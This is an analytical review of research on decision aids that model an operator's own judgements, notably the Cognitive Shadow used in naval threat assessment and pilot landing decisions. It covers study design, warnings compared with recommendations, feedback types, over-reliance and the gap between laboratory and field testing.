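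In the 2025 weather-avoidance study by Ramon Alaman and colleagues, people agreed with the model more often after its advice. The study cannot show whether their final choices were better, because the instructions let each participant decide how much weight to give fuel and distance from the storm. However, all participants had to stay within the available fuel and never cross the most intense part of the storm. Counting how often they broke these two rules before and after advice would have been a small test of decision quality. The researchers could also have shown participants the disputed cases again a week later, without advice, to see whether they stood by the answers they had switched to.

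Salvan and colleagues reported that after warnings from the group model, their four pilots matched the "correct" decision 3.1 percentage points more often on average, or about one more case in 30 for each pilot. They described this gain as statistically significant (p = 0.04), but four pilots are too few to support that claim. If the warnings had no effect and each pilot was equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would improve one time in 16, a probability of about 0.06.

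The bigger problem is that the study counted the majority vote of the same four pilots as the correct decision. The group model nearly always matched that majority, so a pilot who followed every warning would have scored 97 per cent, however dangerous the landings were.

Some of those landings may have been mistakes. The researchers had tried to balance the cases between landing and going around, using a general rule from interviews with expert pilots, but the majority chose to land in nearly all of them. The rule may have been too strict, or the pilots may have been willing to continue approaches they would have rejected in advance. Salvan and colleagues cite earlier research in which half of the pilots persisted with a mistaken decision to land. If the same thing happened here, the group model would warn the one pilot who was right to go around.

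The study also had no unaided group, but compared each pilot's answers before and after a warning. A prompt to look again might help even if the program issuing it contained no information about flying. To test this, a control group could receive the same number of prompts on randomly chosen cases.

### Warnings compared with recommendations

The best evidence for the Cognitive Shadow comes from a 2020 experiment by Lafond and colleagues, in which participants judged the threat from simulated aircraft without support, with the tool in shadowing mode, or with it in recommendation mode. Shadowing made both the participants and the models built from their decisions more accurate. Recommendation had no advantage over working alone. The benefits of shadowing lasted even when the researchers removed the tool without warning.

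Neither mode affected workload. Participants trusted the system less at first in shadowing mode, perhaps because they saw the model's prediction only when it contradicted them, but the difference soon faded. The researchers concluded that shadowing was the better way to set up the assistant.

A model of someone's own judgements can make that person more accurate by flagging cases where they depart from their usual policy. Suppose an operator's policy gives the right answer for 90 aircraft out of 100, but she slips on one aircraft in ten and gives the opposite answer. She then gets 81 of the 90 right, plus one of the other ten by accident, for a total of 82. A perfect model of her policy would warn her about all ten slips. If she followed every warning, she would fix nine mistakes and reverse the one accidental right answer, which would bring her total to 90.

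Warnings of this kind cannot take her beyond 90, because the model repeats her policy's mistakes. If the warnings only caught slips, she would fall back to 82 once the software was gone. The lasting benefit in the experiment therefore suggests that people had become more consistent or had improved their policies. A warning could lead to either by prompting someone to re-examine a case and work out why she had answered differently this time.

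The result is weaker evidence that shadowing is better than recommendation than that it is better than no support. If average scores were 75 per cent without support, 78 with recommendations and 80 with shadowing, and the standard error of each difference were 2.2 points, shadowing would be significantly better than no support and recommendation would not. But the two-point difference between the modes could easily be due to chance. Repeating the direct comparison between the modes with a larger group would give more convincing evidence than the fact that only one of them beat the control condition.

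### Why it may help to warn afterwards

One explanation is that people think harder when they have to commit themselves first. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven decision support* (2023) discusses a group of designs called *cognitive forcing*, which hold back the system's recommendation so that people have to consider the options themselves. These designs aim to reduce over-reliance on the system. They give the user explanatory information from the start, whereas the Cognitive Shadow gives nothing until the operator has decided.

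A related explanation is that when people see a recommendation first, they stop examining the evidence once they find something that fits it. An operator who reads "hostile" may check the aircraft's speed, find that it is high, and never look at its altitude. In shadowing mode she has no answer to confirm, so she has more reason to look at all the evidence.

Shadowing may also provide the model with better data, because the operator answers before the model can influence her.

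The benefit lasted after the researchers switched the software off, which favours the two explanations that involve the person. Better training data could improve the warnings while the software was running, but could not directly help anyone afterwards. The models' higher accuracy fits the third explanation, although it would also result if people were making better decisions for the models to learn from. Eye-trackers can show whether people kept looking at the evidence, which accuracy, workload and trust ratings cannot. The Dalhousie University laboratory that works with Thales on the system has begun to fit participants with them.

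An experiment could separate the third explanation from the others by giving both groups the same model, built beforehand and never updated. If shadowing still did better, the quality of the training data could not be the reason.

### Showing people their own weights, or the right ones

Long before these systems, researchers tried to improve judgement by giving people feedback between cases. Karelaia and Hogarth distinguish three main kinds. *Outcome feedback* gives the correct answer after each judgement. *Cognitive feedback* describes the judge's own policy, for example the weight she has been giving to each cue. *Task information* describes the true relations between the cues and the criterion, such as the weights she ought to be using. The table shows how much G × R_s improved with each kind:

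| Feedback | Task environments | Starting level | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Outcomes | 92 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| The judge's own policy | 25 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Task information | 19 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

On these figures, people who were told the outcomes improved less than people who were told nothing. But the groups started at different levels, and people who start low have more room to improve. Karelaia and Hogarth used regression to adjust for the starting level and features of the task, such as the number of cues. With these adjustments, task information added roughly 0.1 to the improvement. They found no evidence that being told the outcomes or receiving cognitive feedback helped. A 1989 review by Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor also found that people learn more from task information than from feedback about their own policies.

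The effect was clear only for G × R_s. When Karelaia and Hogarth analysed achievement itself, they found no reliable effect for any kind of feedback. The effect on achievement may be too small to detect reliably among tasks that differ in many other ways. In learning tasks, the cues predicted the criterion with an average correlation of 0.82, so a rise of 0.1 in G × R_s should raise achievement by only about 0.08.

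Outcome feedback is a poor way to learn an uncertain task. Suppose 80 per cent of fast contacts are hostile. An operator who always calls them hostile will be right 80 per cent of the time, but will learn that she was wrong about the other fifth. If she responds by calling a random fifth of them friendly, her accuracy falls to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 per cent. Karelaia and Hogarth cite research in which outcome feedback helped with simple tasks of about two cues, but not with complex, uncertain ones.

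A description of a doctor's own policy may show that pain accounts for 60 per cent of her summed weights, but it gives her no reason to think that the figure should be higher or lower. Task information does, which probably explains why it works better. However, an analyst can provide it only where a criterion is available.

In *Improving judgmental forecasts with judgmental bootstrapping and task feedback support*, O'Connor, Remus and Lim (2005) compared task feedback with support closer to recommendation mode. People in a laboratory simulation forecast sales by combining three components. Those given the forecasts of a model of their own judgement did no better than a control group, and worse than those given task feedback. These results held for both accuracy and consistency, in stable conditions and when an unusual event required forecasters to adjust their figures.

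The result for consistency is surprising, because the main potential benefit of a model of the judge is removing inconsistency. People may have ignored the model's forecasts or accepted them too selectively. Lafond and colleagues also found no gain from giving people a model's recommendations in a very different task.

Shadowing has succeeded where cognitive feedback has a poor record, even though both give people information about their own policies. Timing may be one reason for the difference. A list of weights summarises dozens of past judgements, and the judge has to work out what to do about them, whereas a warning concerns a single case that she can still change. An experiment could test this by giving one group warnings and another a regular summary of its captured weights.

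### Relying on the model too much

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) describe how people can misuse a decision aid by relying on it so heavily that they miss its errors, or by relying on themselves so heavily that they ignore its good advice. They also cite evidence that people's preferences do not predict how well they perform on cognitive tasks. Salvan and colleagues report that pilots liked the idea of the expert community endorsing or challenging their decisions. This approval may help an airline introduce the system, but it does not show that the pilots would fly more safely with it.

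With shadowing, people can rely on the system too much without ever following a recommendation, because they may take the absence of a warning as confirmation. In the example of the operator whose policy is right for 90 aircraft in 100, a perfect model of her policy would produce no warning for 90 of her decisions, and 81 of these would be right. The absence of a warning would therefore be mildly reassuring, but the other nine decisions would be mistakes that result from her policy, and the model would reproduce all of them.

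She may also take less care. Suppose the software helps her correct 60 per cent of her slips. If she slips ten times in 100 decisions, four slips get through. If she relaxes because she expects a warning, and slips 20 times, eight get through, which is hardly better than the ten she would have made alone. If the software then failed, all 20 would get through. In the experiment by Lafond and colleagues, accuracy held up after the tool was removed, which is reassuring, but people who have used it every day for a year may react differently.

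A little evidence suggests that people do not accept advice blindly. In the weather-avoidance study, participants in the experimental group whose edited cases differed more from the originals also rejected more of the recommendations (a correlation of 0.50 among 22 people). Larger edits tended to make their models worse, so these participants may have noticed that the advice was poor. But they may instead have found the task confusing and treated the advice as arbitrarily as they had edited the cases. A better test would deliberately include some wrong warnings among cases with known answers, then count how many correct decisions people abandoned and how many mistakes they fixed.

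The system may also make habits rigid. Lafond and colleagues designed the Cognitive Shadow to treat departures from someone's usual pattern as probable errors, which is reasonable while that pattern is good. But suppose a new guideline reverses the right answer for a type of case that makes up 5% of the work. A model trained on 200 old decisions has about ten examples of that type. If it predicts whatever the expert has done most often, its prediction will change only after 11 new decisions of that type, which will take about 220 cases. Until then, the expert will get a warning nearly every time she follows the guideline.

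Researchers could test whether the support makes people slower to adapt by changing the correct rule halfway through an experiment and comparing the aided and unaided groups. They should include false warnings in the same comparison. Workload did not rise in the 2020 experiment, but people have little time to grow tired of interruptions in a short simulation.

### Students in place of experts

Naval officers are hard to recruit for experiments. In Dalhousie University's *Building the human‑AI teams that will defend Canada’s sovereignty together* (2026), Heather Neyedli, who leads the Dalhousie laboratory, says her team almost never deals directly with military experts, who may not be able to speak openly about their work. The team instead builds simulations that ordinary people can learn, which she says recreate the thinking rather than the classified system.

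Simplified tasks let researchers know the right answers and recruit enough people to compare different versions of the system, but these tasks may not recreate an expert's thinking. In the baseline study by Schulze and colleagues, the participants, mostly students, learned the counting rule with a visual aid and then had to apply it from memory. They may often have made mistakes because they forgot the rule or miscounted, whereas an experienced officer may make mistakes by misreading an unfamiliar situation.

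Students may also gain more from support than experts would. Karelaia and Hogarth found that people who started with more expertise tended to improve less with practice. Experts were also more consistent than novices after adjusting for differences between tasks, so a system that works by catching inconsistency would find less of it in experts' judgements. This fits the results for replacing the judge with a model, where the model's advantage nearly disappeared among experts.

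Laboratory and field tasks also differ. Among the studies for which Karelaia and Hogarth could classify the overlap between cues, the cues were uncorrelated in 62 per cent of laboratory tasks and in none of the field tasks. Zhang, Storath and colleagues (2023) criticise experiments on decision aids for often treating a decision as a single choice from a list. They contrast this with a flight whose crew chose to divert to Vienna, ran out of fuel and crash-landed just short of the runway. A crew in that position has to keep revising its fuel estimate, and its earlier choices limit the later ones.

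Experts and novices may respond differently to the same feature. In their 2022 paper on simulated landings, Ramon Alaman and colleagues mention a study by McGuirl and Sarter in which information about a system's confidence improved the decisions of expert pilots. In an earlier experiment with the Cognitive Shadow, such information had no effect on novices. The two studies used different systems, so expertise may not explain the difference. Still, Schulze and colleagues plan to add confidence values to their own task. If their participants are again mostly students, a null result would be weak evidence about whether naval officers should see these values.

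The student experiments are still useful. If shadowing works better than recommendation for students because they have to think before they see an answer, the same may well be true of officers, even if the size of the gain is different. But experiments on students cannot show whether the system would help a particular expert enough to justify the false warnings.

### What has been tested in real operations

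The trials of the Cognitive Shadow described here all used simulations or cases on a screen. According to Dalhousie University, Canada's defence research agency was still considering the system in February 2026. Aren Hunter, who heads a maritime section at the agency, said the university investigates questions so that the agency can then validate the answers with the operational community. The hospital systems that show what colleagues would do are at a similar stage, with no reported trial in patient care.

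Daniel Lafond of Thales presents the system as a safety net for people who are overloaded, tired or facing ambiguous situations. Experienced operators are most likely to make mistakes in those conditions, which a 90-minute session with students hardly reproduces. A more relevant trial would test serving operators near the end of a long watch, using recorded tracks of ships that investigators had since identified. Because the tracks would be recordings, the trial would put nobody at risk.

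A live trial could follow if that one went well. It could assign whole crews to work with or without the system for several months. Switching the warnings on for only some watches would take far fewer crews to get a clear answer, because each operator would serve as her own comparison. But if the benefits last after the tool is gone, as they did in the 2020 experiment, an operator who had warnings on Monday would still benefit from them on Tuesday, and the trial would underestimate the effect.
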